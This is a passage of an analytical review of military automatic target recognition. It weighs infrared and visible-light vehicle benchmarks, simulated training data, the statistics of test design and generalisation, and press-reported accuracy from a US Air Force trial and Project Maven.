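Most infrared studies use the DSIAC (or SENSIAC) videos from the US Army's night vision laboratory. They show eight military and two civilian vehicles driving in circles in a desert by day and night, at distances of 1 to 5 km. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) counts 189 infrared and 97 visible videos of 1,800 frames each. Many papers call the set public, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) says only researchers in NATO countries can get it.

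In *YOLOatr* (2025), Safdar, Akram and colleagues trained detectors on four of the vehicles (T-72, BTR-70, pickup truck and SUV) at distances of 1.0 to 2.5 km. On other frames at the same distances, the standard YOLOv5s detector had an mAP50 of 99.4%, and their modified version had 99.6%. At 3.0 km, the scores fell to 26.3% and 37.7%.

The high scores come from a very easy test, the infrared counterpart of the two-degree test on MSTAR. The set has one infrared video of each vehicle for each distance and time of day, so the training and test frames came from the same videos. A vehicle drives two full circles in a minute, according to *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020), so it turns only 0.4° between frames. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) warn in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*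 that such splits can give unrealistically high scores.

The fall at 3.0 km is surprisingly large. Moving from 2.5 to 3.0 km shrinks the vehicle's image by only a sixth, and the training software had already resized images at random by up to 30%, enough to make a vehicle at 2.5 km look as small as one at about 3.6 km, so smaller size alone probably can't explain the loss. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the clutter also changes with distance. If each distance has its own patch of desert, the detector may have learned the patches, as radar networks learned the grass around MSTAR vehicles. A test with the vehicles masked could show whether it did, but the paper doesn't include one.

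At 3.0 km, the modified detector had an mAP50 of 62.2% for the T-72 but only 16.3% for the pickup truck. Safdar and colleagues attribute the gap to the tank's larger size and stronger heat signature. Misplaced boxes also lower mAP50, so it is unclear how often the detector misclassified a vehicle.

Kwan and colleagues separated detection from classification, using one network to find vehicles of seven types and another, ResNet-18, to classify them. They trained one pair of networks on videos at 1.5 km for the three shorter distances and another pair on videos at 3.0 km for the longer distances. With seven types, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

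| Distance | Visible: frames with a detection | Visible: accuracy | Infrared by day: frames with a detection | Infrared by day: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 km | 99% | 82% | 64% | 59% |
| 1.5 km (training) | 100% | 87% | 97% | 61% |
| 2.0 km | 99% | 58% | 64% | 51% |
| 2.5 km | 38% | 46% | 53% | 52% |
| 3.0 km (training) | 91% | 31% | 100% | 62% |
| 3.5 km | 15% | 29% | 38% | 46% |

In visible images, moving 500 m closer lowered accuracy by five points, while moving 500 m farther away lowered it by 29. Accuracy fell less at the shorter distance because the details the classifier had learned to use were still visible, whereas some were lost at the longer distance. At 2.0 km, the classifier labeled just over half of the T-72 frames "SUV". The accuracy figures exclude frames without a detection. At 3.5 km, the software detected and correctly labeled a vehicle in only about 4% of visible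 frames.

These numbers are lower than an ordinary camera would give, because Kwan and colleagues tested a design that saves data by adding five frames into one. During those five frames, a vehicle crossing the view at 10 mph moves about 0.75 m, which smears it over five pixels at 1.5 km. The rows marked as training distances are scores on the training videos. The visible classifier could therefore learn little from the small, blurred targets at 3.0 km, where it scored 31% even without a change of distance.

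### Day, night and the other side of the vehicle

Day and night infrared images of the same vehicle can look very different. *Joint Infrared Target Recognition and Segmentation Using a Shape Manifold-Aware Level Set* illustrates this with images of a BTR-70 and a T-72 taken from identical angles by day and by night.

Kwan and colleagues found infrared more accurate at night than by day. Averaged over the seven vehicles, their software detected a vehicle in 97% of night frames and 53% of day frames at 2.5 km, and in 60% and 38% at 3.5 km. Night images are easier in this desert, perhaps because the sun no longer heats the ground unevenly. But Kwan and colleagues trained separate networks for day and night, so they didn't measure how a network trained by day performs after dark. Safdar and colleagues mixed day and night images in both training and test, and Mital and colleagues used only night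 images, so neither study tested this either.

The same test can't be run on the set's visible images because the set has no visible video recorded at night, as *IR2VI* (2018) notes. Researchers have also used the set to study a change of sensor. For example, *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation* (2024) starts from labelled infrared images and labels visible ones. But the method adapts to unlabelled images from the new sensor, so its results wouldn't show how much accuracy an unadapted classifier loses.

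Changing a vehicle's heading seems to reduce accuracy less than it does in radar images. Mital and colleagues trained a small detector on eight vehicles at 1 to 2 km, using only headings within 20° of 0° or 180°. It still reached 90.0% mAP50 when tested on headings within 20° of 90° or 270°, at least 50° from any training heading. On the ATRNet-STAR azimuth test, no radar network exceeded 50% accuracy in any range of new directions.

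Some features remain visible in an infrared image when the vehicle turns, such as its height and a hot engine that can be seen from several sides. The infrared test is also much easier than the radar test. It has eight types instead of 40, and the training and test frames show the same vehicles on the same ground, probably with similar heat patterns. The paper gives no score for familiar headings, so the loss could be anything up to ten points.

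Some of the 90% may also come from the vehicle's surroundings. Mital and colleagues used SHAP, which approximates the Shapley values used on MSTAR, to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the detector's answer. By their measure, the detector's focus inside the vehicle's box was only 39%, rising to 54% when they added simulated images to the training set.

### Training on simulated photographs and heat images

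Visible-light images are easier to simulate than radar images. The simulator doesn't have to calculate phase, so small errors in a 3D model matter much less. Even so, simulation alone has not been enough to tell similar vehicles apart.

In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (2024), Heslinga, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, placed 3D models of 15 military vehicles in front of photographed scenes and rendered 800 images of each type. The images varied in background, direction, distance, paint and the position of movable parts. A second simulated set varied far less. For example, it had four backgrounds instead of 100. The test set was 449 real photographs from the internet. "Real" in this table means the number of real training photographs per type.

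| Training images | Mask R-CNN: mAP | Mask R-CNN: mAP50 | Grounding DINO: mAP | Grounding DINO: mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, little variety | 19.2% | 28.1% | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| Simulated, full variety | 33.8% | 41.1% | 33.7% | 37.4% |
| 2 real | 27.2% | 38.3% | 23.7% | 26.3% |
| 2 real + simulated, full variety | 55.9% | 70.1% | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| 8 real | 55.4% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 68.1% |
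| 8 real + simulated, full variety | 69.1% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 84.6% |
| 24 real | 72.2% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 90.2% |
| 24 real + simulated, full variety | 76.2% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 94.7% |

Adding two photographs per type (30 in total) raised Mask R-CNN's mAP50 from 41% to 70%. With 24 photographs per type, the simulated images added less than three points.

Accuracy depends heavily on how similar the vehicles are. In earlier work by the same group, a detector trained only on simulated images had an mAP50 of 95% on four quite distinct vehicles. The set of 15 includes three howitzers and four vehicles that the group classes as battle tanks. Heslinga and colleagues think the 3D models may lack the details that distinguish such similar vehicles. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) studied the related problem that some vehicle types have much better 3D models than others.

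The classifiers trained on real photographs would probably score lower in the field, because their training and test photographs came from the same internet search, and people tend to publish clear, well-lit pictures of whole vehicles. The simulated distances were only 10 to 100 m, so the results don't apply to a tank a few pixels high.

For infrared, d’Acremont and colleagues trained classifiers entirely on simulated images, comparing three training sets, and tested them on 40,000 real images. The first set showed vehicles with flat, uniform hot spots. The second used better 3D models and let heat spread across each surface, and the third also used real infrared images and temperature measurements to correct the simulation. All six classifiers identified more vehicles when trained on the third set than on the first. The group's own network gained 6.2% with the second set and 14.7% with the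 third.

The second and third training sets had the same number of images, so the difference between their results is good evidence that correct temperatures matter. But the paper reports only gains in accuracy, so it doesn't show how far the classifiers were from being useful. The correction also requires measurements of real vehicles, which an army may not have for a foreign tank.

The same paper shows how much a classifier can depend on the detector that locates the vehicle. In simulated images, the group shifted the bounding box off the vehicle's centre. The group's own network stayed above 80% accuracy until the error reached 30% of the box's size, while the other networks did so only up to an error of 10%. For a T-72 at 3 km, 10% of the height is less than one pixel.

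Making simulated images less realistic can sometimes improve a detector, however. Mital and colleagues added 9,000 simulated images that covered the missing headings, and mAP50 rose from 90.0% to 94.6%. The detector still sometimes mistook the hot engine panel of a ZSU-23-4 for the exhaust of a BTR-70, so they made the panel unrealistically dark in the simulated images. They also made the simulated SUV's surface less shiny, which was more realistic. Each change alone raised mAP50 to 95.7%, and both together raised it to 96.1%. They chose these changes partly by studying test images, so the 1.5-point gain may not carry over to new data.

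### Do large pretrained models narrow the gap?

When Heslinga and colleagues trained detectors for military vehicles on simulated images alone, Grounding DINO had the same mAP as Mask R-CNN and an mAP50 nearly four points lower. Grounding DINO had been pretrained on very large collections of images and text, while Mask R-CNN had been pretrained on a smaller collection of everyday photographs. Grounding DINO should have scored higher if broad pretraining made up for the differences between simulated and real images.

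Grounding DINO pulled ahead only when it had more real photographs. With 24 per type and no simulated images, its advantage was 13 points in mAP but only three in mAP50. The gain therefore came mostly from more accurate boxes, as Heslinga and colleagues also suggest, rather than from better identification of the types. Some of the test photographs may also have been in Grounding DINO's pretraining data, since both include images from the web.

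Pretraining on photographs may help even less with infrared. Safdar and colleagues got slightly better results when they trained their detector from scratch than when they pretrained it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A larger model doesn't necessarily help either. With the same real and simulated images, the largest detector that Mital and colleagues tried scored 89.6%, five points lower than the smallest.

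Recent work uses pretrained models to make training images instead. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) trains an image generator on 8 or 24 real photographs of each vehicle type and adds its output to the training set. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) cites a project that turns colour photographs into infrared images to train vehicle detectors for unfamiliar drone footage. Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen still render their images from 3D models, but train a newer type of detector on them. All three approaches start from some real images, so they don't solve the problem of a vehicle nobody has photographed.

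### Compared with radar

Classifiers for both kinds of sensor lose accuracy in new places. Radar classifiers lost most of their accuracy in unfamiliar scenes on ATRNet-STAR, and the building detectors trained in Atlanta were almost useless in other cities. In both cases the training images covered too few places for a network to learn which features belong to the object.

Radar and imagery classifiers both also lose accuracy when they are trained on simulated images. The best radar classifiers trained this way reached 87% accuracy on ten MSTAR vehicles, while the TNO detectors had an mAP50 of about 40% on 15 vehicles. This doesn't mean that radar images are easier to simulate, because the radar test had centred vehicles on open grass, while the TNO detectors had to find vehicles in photographs from many places and cameras and distinguish more vehicles that look alike.

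Distance is mainly a problem for cameras, since a radar can keep its resolution as distance increases. Darkness affects visible cameras and engine heat affects infrared ones, but a radar image depends on neither. However, a change of polarization or slightly rougher ground can alter a radar image in ways that would hardly show in a camera image.

The effects of vertical viewing angle on radar and optical classifiers cannot be compared fairly, because the radar tests score how well vehicles are identified and the best optical test scores how well buildings are outlined. These camera studies also do not test vehicle variants, as some MSTAR studies do. There is little evidence on snow, and the drop in accuracy that press reports describe for Project Maven, a US military image-analysis programme, did not come from a published experiment.

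Researchers could measure one of the missing losses with existing data. The DSIAC set has infrared videos of the same vehicles at the same distances by day and by night, so they could train a classifier on the day videos and test it on the night ones.

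## How well do test results predict accuracy under untested conditions?

Nobody can test a classifier under every condition it will meet, so a buyer has to estimate from existing tests how accurate it will be on other vehicles, in other places and on other days. Whether that is possible depends first on what the testers kept out of the training data.

### Keeping the test data separate

Developers need three sets of images. The training algorithm uses the training set to adjust the network's weights. Developers use the tuning set to choose settings, such as how much noise to add to the images or when to stop training. The test set should play no part in either step, because choosing settings by test score favours those that happen to suit the test images.

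Separate sets are not enough if the chips in them are near-copies of each other. What a high score supports depends on the unit that the testers held back:

| Held back from training | What a high score supports | Public example |
|---|---|---|
| Random chips | Recognition of the same vehicles on the same pass | SOC-40 |
| A flight | The same vehicles on the same ground, from a slightly different angle | The usual MSTAR test |
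| Individual vehicles | Other vehicles of the same type on similar ground | The T-72 variant tests |
| Places | New ground and surroundings | The ATRNet-STAR scene test |
| Days | Other weather, soil moisture and radar calibration | None in common use |

The day an image is collected matters even for a radar that works in any weather. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, notes that a radar's calibration can drift during a mission, which makes the whole image brighter or darker by an unknown factor. Rescaling each chip's brightness would correct this drift, but not the change in contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings after rain.

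The tuning set needs the same separation from the training set. If its chips come from the same passes as the training chips, developers will pick the settings that best exploit the ground the two sets share, and they won't notice the loss of accuracy until someone flies over a new site.

A 1995 planning report for the MSTAR programme, *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues), provided for contractors to evaluate their own software and for separate, independent evaluations. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) reports that the programme had by then run regular independent evaluations for three years. Users of the public MSTAR images have no independent evaluation. They all have access to the test images, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf consider the evaluation unrealistic for that reason.

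Reusing a test set probably has only a small direct effect on scores. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on the 539 measured test chips of SAMPLE, and each version has a true accuracy of 95%. Their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.94 points, and the best of the 20 would average 96.8%, about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. On the 3,203 MSTAR chips, with a true accuracy of 99%, the gain would be only 0.3 points. Both gains shrink if the versions tend to miss the same chips, as they usually would. Reusing a test set can therefore change which method ranks first, but it can't explain losses of 20 or 70 points under new conditions. Almost three decades of choosing designs that suit ten vehicle types on open grass may have done more harm, but nobody has measured that effect.

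### What 99% on 3,203 chips covers

If a classifier gets a share p of n independent chips right, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.99 × 0.01 / 3,203) ≈ 0.0018,

or 0.18 percentage points. The usual 95% interval then runs from 98.7% to 99.3%. It describes what would happen if the radar recorded another 3,203 chips of the same vehicles on the same ground.

The 3,203 chips show only 14 physical vehicles, and all 14 appear in both the training and the test data, according to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's list of serial numbers. Dudgeon distinguishes recognizing a type from identifying an individual, such as telling T-72 number A08 from T-72 number A12. The test can't separate these two abilities for the 2S1 howitzer, which appears only as number b01, because a network that had memorized a dent on b01 could score as well as one that had learned what 2S1s have in common.

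Statisticians have a correction for samples that come in groups. With m chips per vehicle, and a correlation ρ between errors on chips of the same vehicle, n chips are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here m is about 229. A modest correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,203 chips to the equivalent of 135 and raises the standard error to 0.86 points. If the classifier always got a given vehicle either entirely right or entirely wrong, ρ would be 1, the sample would be worth 14 chips and the standard error would be 2.7 points. But the correction assumes that the 14 are a random sample of vehicles that were not in training. Since all of them were, no value of ρ makes the interval apply to a fifteenth vehicle, let alone to a new site.

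Testing on new vehicles would fix this, but it takes many of them. Suppose the classifier fails badly on a share q of all vehicles. The chance that 14 randomly chosen vehicles include none of these is (1 − q)¹⁴, which is still 5% when q is 19%. A classifier that passes on all 14 could therefore still fail badly on almost one vehicle in five. Ruling out a share above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 vehicles without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to sites, so the classifier could still fail badly at up to 45% of sites after five new sites without a failure.

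In the best public result of this kind, Wang and colleagues trained a network on one T-72, and it scored at least 98% on ten others. By the same calculation, it could still fail on up to 26% of T-72s. Even that figure assumes the ten were a random sample of the world's T-72s, but they were the ones the US programme could get.

### Extensibility and scalability

A 1995 report by Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues sorts everything that shapes an image into three groups. Class factors are what the software must determine, such as the vehicle's type and orientation. Known factors, such as the depression and squint angles, affect the image but are available to the software. Noise factors, including receiver noise, dents and small moving parts, are unknown, and the software doesn't estimate them. A good image feature should respond strongly to class factors, predictably to known factors and hardly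 at all to noise factors.

For a known factor, engineers can measure accuracy at several values and look up the right figure before each flight. For a noise factor, they also need to know how often each state occurs, because the accuracy in the field is a weighted average,

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ,

where Aᵢ is the accuracy under condition i and wᵢ is the share of vehicles found in that condition. Tests supply the accuracies but not the weights. If a classifier is right 95% of the time in the open and 20% of the time among trees, its overall accuracy is 87.5% when a tenth of the vehicles stand among trees and 50% when six-tenths do. An enemy who wants to hide can choose the weights.

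In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, the programme's evaluators (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) distinguish four measures of performance by how the test conditions relate to the training data and to the conditions that the system can model. Accuracy, in this narrow sense, is performance under conditions that the training images contained. Extensibility is performance under conditions that were missing from those images but that the system can compute, such as a new turret position generated from a 3D model. Robustness is performance under conditions outside both groups, and utility is performance under the conditions of actual use.

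In these terms, the 99% on MSTAR measures accuracy, and the 87% that Camus and colleagues reached with simulated training images comes closer to measuring extensibility. The changed-condition tests of ATRNet-STAR measure robustness, because an ordinary network has no model of the new condition. None of these scores measures utility.

In the same paper, scalability means how the effort grows as the system has to cover more types and conditions. Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. Ten vehicle types seen from 72 azimuths and four depression angles, with eight turret positions and five pieces of equipment each present or absent, make 737,280 different images, not counting changes in the ground or trees that block the view. The usual MSTAR training set has 3,671 images. El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar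 Imagery*, warn that this growth may overwhelm classifiers that rely on features of recorded images, and they favour systems with physical models of the target. Such systems still need tests, and the number of combinations to test grows just as fast.

### Why single losses don't add up

The common MSTAR tests and the official ATRNet-STAR tests are each designed to change one condition. A real mission can change several at once, so readers may be tempted to combine the published losses.

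Adding the accuracy losses from separate changes in conditions can give an impossible result. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 96.0% on SOC-40 to 16.5% in new scenes and 21.1% at new azimuths, losses of 79.5 and 74.9 points. Subtracting both losses from 96.0% gives −58%. Multiplying 96.0% by the fraction of accuracy kept under each change gives 3.6%, which is at least possible. Including the change in depression angle from 15° to 30° lowers the estimate to 2.4%, slightly below the 2.5% expected from random guessing among 40 types.

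Rescaling the scores so that chance counts as zero would solve that problem, but a more basic problem is that an average doesn't show which vehicles the classifier got wrong. Suppose a new angle causes errors on 20 of 100 vehicles and a new polarization causes errors on 30. Making both changes might leave 70 vehicles classified correctly if the 20 are all among the 30, or 50 if the two groups don't overlap. Multiplying the two accuracies, 80% and 70%, gives 56%, which is correct only if the two kinds of error are independent.

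Even 50 is not a safe lower limit. A classifier picks the type with the highest score, so the correct type can lose much of its lead without causing an error. Suppose the correct type leads by 10 points, and a turned turret and a new angle each reduce that lead by 6. Either change alone leaves the answer right, but both together make it wrong. Testing each change separately could therefore show no loss of accuracy, even if the two together would cause a severe loss.

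Conditions also interact physically. For example, a wall can hide most of a tank at a depression angle of 15° but none of it at 30°. Testing different angles in the open, or testing walls only at 30°, would not reveal this. In other cases the combined loss should be smaller than expected. A new band and a new polarization may both disturb the same pattern of bright points, so once one has disrupted the pattern, the other can reduce accuracy only a little further.

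The public MSTAR results include one accidental test of two conditions changing at once. In the depression-angle test by Wang and colleagues, both the angle and the individual T-72 were new, and the network lost more accuracy on that tank than expected from separate tests of each change. The two changes appear to have reinforced each other, but the evidence comes from a single vehicle, and the list of possible target classes differed between the tests.

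In 1998, John Mossing and Timothy Ross designed an experiment that tested accuracy both near the training conditions and far from them. They changed one condition at a time, then several together. Both kinds of test are needed to tell whether the combined loss in accuracy is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The size of any such difference depends on the classifier, so a result from a 1990s algorithm would not carry over to a modern network, but researchers could repeat the design.

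Estimating the effects of combined changes need not require testing every combination. If each of the five changes in ATRNet-STAR is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations. The official tests cover the case with no deliberate change and the five single changes, leaving 26 combinations untested. A standard statistical design could estimate all five single effects and all ten interactions between pairs from 16 well-chosen combinations, provided that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

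### Modelling accuracy as a function of conditions

Another approach is to calculate accuracy without testing every case. Dudgeon surveyed such attempts for a US defence programme. The main aim was to find the best accuracy any algorithm could reach with a given sensor, so that nobody would spend money on software to separate two targets that look identical in the data.

The Bayesian version starts from probability distributions. Suppose software tells two equally common tanks apart by their measured length alone, their average lengths differ by d, and the measurements of each follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best possible accuracy is

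Φ(d / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a difference of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.25 m, this is 84%. If trees double the standard deviation, it falls to 69%. Here, at least, accuracy is an explicit function of the operating condition.

A related method from information theory treats the sensor and its processing as a noisy communication channel. Naming one of ten equally common types takes 3.3 bits of information, and no later processing can recover bits that the sensor has lost.

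Both methods depend on their assumptions. A second measurement as good as length raises the 84% to 92% if its errors are independent of the errors in length, but doesn't help if the errors are identical. Dudgeon also warns that real distributions often have more extreme values than a bell curve, so engineers who assume a bell curve underestimate false alarms. If a detector's threshold lies four standard deviations above the average score for clutter, a bell curve predicts about three false alarms among 100,000 pieces of clutter. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails predicts about 175.

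If the equations become too hard, engineers can simulate many cases or run the algorithm on a large collection of images. Dudgeon cautioned that running it on images may give little insight into situations missing from the collection. El-Darymli and colleagues made the same criticism 18 years later, in 2016. In *ATR performance modeling concepts*, published the same year, Ross, Baker and colleagues described models that take operating conditions as input and return the probabilities of the classifier's outputs. They wrote that many such models existed, but rarely one that fitted a particular need.

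The effect of a change in the mix of vehicle types can be calculated exactly, as long as the images of each type stay the same. In the 2022 test by Camus and colleagues, a classifier trained on simulated images recognized 95.9% of 2S1s and 47.6% of BRDM-2s. Average accuracy on these two types would be 71.8% with equal numbers of both and 59.7% with three BRDM-2s for every 2S1. It is also reasonable to estimate accuracy between tested conditions, such as at a depression angle of 37° from results at 30° and 45°, if accuracy changes smoothly. Neither method can predict accuracy in a forest from tests in open fields, because a forest is not an intermediate condition between them.

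### Do benchmark figures overstate accuracy in the field?

Benchmark results almost certainly overstate accuracy in real use for a classifier used just as the benchmark tested it. El-Darymli and colleagues write that standard operating conditions will not often persist in real use, and the losses under new conditions are well measured, at least for civilian vehicles on ATRNet-STAR. It is less clear how much of the overstatement comes from training and test images sharing the same ground. Background alone is enough to identify most MSTAR image chips, yet removing it lowers a network's accuracy by less than a percentage point in the standard test. Public tests have hardly measured the effect of several conditions changing at once.

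Accuracy scores also leave out objects that are not on the classifier's list, although Dudgeon expects such objects in most real situations. If half the chips show them and the classifier must always name one of its ten types, 99% accuracy on the listed types becomes at most 49.5% overall. Allowing an "unknown" answer helps, but the classifier will then also reject some vehicles it should have named. The usual scores do not count these mistaken rejections or the unlisted objects that the classifier labels as one of its ten types.

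Defenders of fielded systems can argue that an army does not have to use a classifier in this way. The army may have far more images than the public sets contain. It can look at a vehicle several times, it knows the depression angle, and it can retrain the network when conditions change.

Training data that covers the test conditions helps a great deal. Shaya's networks recognized more than 80% of vehicles at any depression angle that the training set included. Quantity alone helps less, since SARATR-X failed in new scenes despite pre-training on a large collection of radar images. Retraining can work with very few images, at least in visible light, where it worked for the TNO detectors with two photographs per type.

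Evidence on repeated looks is thinner. In *Evaluation of fusion-based ATR technology*, Irvine, Mossing and colleagues (2002) expected significant gains from combining images and sensors, but called sound methods for evaluating such systems a major challenge. The difficulty is again that errors may not be independent. If each look is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of three looks are right 89.6% of the time. But suppose a tenth of the vehicles carry unfamiliar equipment and the classifier recognizes them in only 20% of looks, while still averaging 80% over all vehicles. Requiring two correct looks out of three then gives 86.7% accuracy overall, but accuracy on the unfamiliar vehicles falls from 20% to about 10%. Combining repeated looks this way reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones, which account for most of the losses from changed conditions.

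Knowing the depression angle is useful only if the library has images of every likely vehicle at that angle, because a network tends to mistake a vehicle type missing from the library for one that is in it. Dudgeon also suggests using maps and earlier reports, for example to rule out vehicles that can't cross the terrain, but leaves open how much this would help.

The evidence for the accuracy losses is therefore stronger than the evidence for the remedies, which researchers have mostly tried one at a time and in small tests. Governments may know more. *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar Final Report of NATO RTO SET-053/RTG-29* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008) reports how specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organizations compared radar classifiers on the same vehicles with the same methods, but it is marked "NATO RESTRICTED".

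## What has been reported from military trials and operations?

Most military test results are secret, so the public evidence is mostly remarks by officers, developers and journalists. The remarks usually include an accuracy figure and sometimes a cause, but they almost never describe the test design.

### The US Air Force trial

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then given images from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was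 90%. He blamed the training data.

The 90% is the program's confidence in its answers, not its accuracy under the original conditions. Simpson did not give that accuracy, so the size of the loss is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, and he did not say which change caused the loss.

He also did not say what counted as a correct answer, which matters when an image contains several missiles. Suppose each image shows four, and the program identifies each one correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If an image counts as correct only when all four answers are right, the program would score 0.7⁴, or 24%, so a score of 25% could come from a program that identifies most missiles correctly. But if the program only had to say whether each object was a missile, and half of them were, guessing would score 50%, and 25% would be worse than chance.

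The number of images is also missing. Five correct answers out of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%, while 50 out of 200 would give about 19% to 32%.

The trial resembles the depression-angle test on ATRNet-STAR, in which ConvNeXt scored 21.3% at 60° after training at 15°. The scores are similar only by coincidence, because ConvNeXt had 40 types to choose from and the radar stayed the same. Simpson's second sensor was probably not an imaging radar, because these radars look sideways. A radar looking straight down can't easily separate points to the left and right of the flight path, since they are equally far away. If the first sensor was a radar and the second a camera, the change was far larger than any change of band or polarization.

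The confidence figure adds something that Shaya's experiments on missing angles did not measure. A network typically turns its score z for each type into a confidence with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)].

The confidences add up to 100% over the types the network knows. With two types, the network gives one 90% confidence if its score is 2.2 points higher than the other's, even if the image looks like nothing in the training data. If the Air Force program worked this way and 90% was typical of its wrong answers, a rule that sent every answer below 80% confidence to an analyst would have missed most of the errors. But Simpson did not say how the program calculated its confidence, or whether 90% was an average.

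Later accounts changed some details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* described the target as a surface-to-air missile. In 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One describes a test and doesn't say where the images came from.

### Project Maven's first deployment

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. That December, it sent the project's algorithms to an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* reported that after a few days the algorithms correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. The team refined the software six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%.

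The team had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of older drone video from the Middle East. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location was slightly different, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The improvement resembles the TNO result with military vehicles, where a few real photographs of each type greatly improved detectors trained on simulated images. But Shanahan gave no score on the older video, so the initial loss is unknown. Some of the 20-point gain could have come from easier footage on later days, since nobody reported running the old and new versions on the same video.

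With video, the score also depends on whether evaluators count frames or cars. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a car in 80% of frames misses it in about six frames every second. The same detector could score almost 100% if evaluators counted the car as found after a single detection.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Maven, describes this problem in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). When the team first tried the algorithms in Somalia, the detections flickered on and off, which distracted the analysts so much that they soon stopped using them. It is unclear whether this was part of the same deployment, but it shows that a detector can have a respectable score and still be unusable.

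### Later figures for Maven

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, summarized by York (2024) in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Manson gave further figures to The Wire China in 2026, and *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of her book, adds a figure for Afghanistan.

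| Place or condition | Objects | Reported score | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 2017, first days | People, cars, types of building | About 60% | Government Executive |
| Middle East, 2017, after updates | The same | Around 80% | Government Executive |
| Afghanistan | Apparently people | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | Apparently people | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
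| Ukraine, before retraining | Tanks and other objects | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Reported in 2024 | Tanks | About 60% | York |
| Reported in 2024, in snow | Tanks | 30% | York |

The table's 2017 and 2024 figures for Maven measure different tasks, so they do not show that it got worse. The 80% covers people, cars and buildings in video from one type of small drone, while the 60% covers tanks in several kinds of imagery. Maven also has more than one classifier. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. None of the published figures is attributed to a specific algorithm.

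Air Force Times repeats the 2024 figures and attributes them to Pentagon data, but it applies the 60% to "objects" instead of tanks and extends the low score from snow to bad weather and poor visibility in general. It is unclear whether the 60% includes the snow images. If it does, and a fifth of the images showed snow, accuracy on the other images would be 67.5%.

### Soldiers and software

The software's 60% and the soldiers' 84% may not be comparable. If they are, the software made two and a half times as many errors as the soldiers. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline, so the 84% may come from a later test. The published summaries omit how long the soldiers had for each image and whether they saw the same images as the software. They also include no human score in snow, so some of the 30-point drop may be due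 to images that are hard for anyone.

Software can also be useful when it is less accurate than a person, because it is faster. *Point, click, destroy* retells a case in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view before a drone strike, while Maven took less than a second on the same video. This is one example, picked because the software did well, but it shows a benefit that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

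The 60% score also leaves out false alarms. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, according to the same review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. If an area of 100 km² contained 50 tanks and the software found 60% of them, it would report 30 real tanks and 1,000 incorrect detections, so only about 3% of its reports would be right. This is only an illustration, because the two figures probably come from different tests and the incorrect detections may include other kinds of object. Raising the confidence threshold would remove some false alarms but also lose some tanks, so a 60% score means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

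### New ground, snow and damaged tanks

Maven's drop from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines resembles the losses in the scene test on ATRNet-STAR. *Point, click, destroy* attributes it to people walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. But Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the background. They also seem to describe how well the software detected people, which is a different task from telling vehicle types apart.

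In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognize tanks, had trouble with snow and could not tell when a tank had lost its turret. The last failure matters for damage assessment because a tank without a turret is no longer a threat. The cause may simply be that the training data had no class for destroyed tanks, in which case the software could not give the right answer however well it recognized the hull. Otherwise, the failure looks like a more extreme form of the turned-turret problem on MSTAR.

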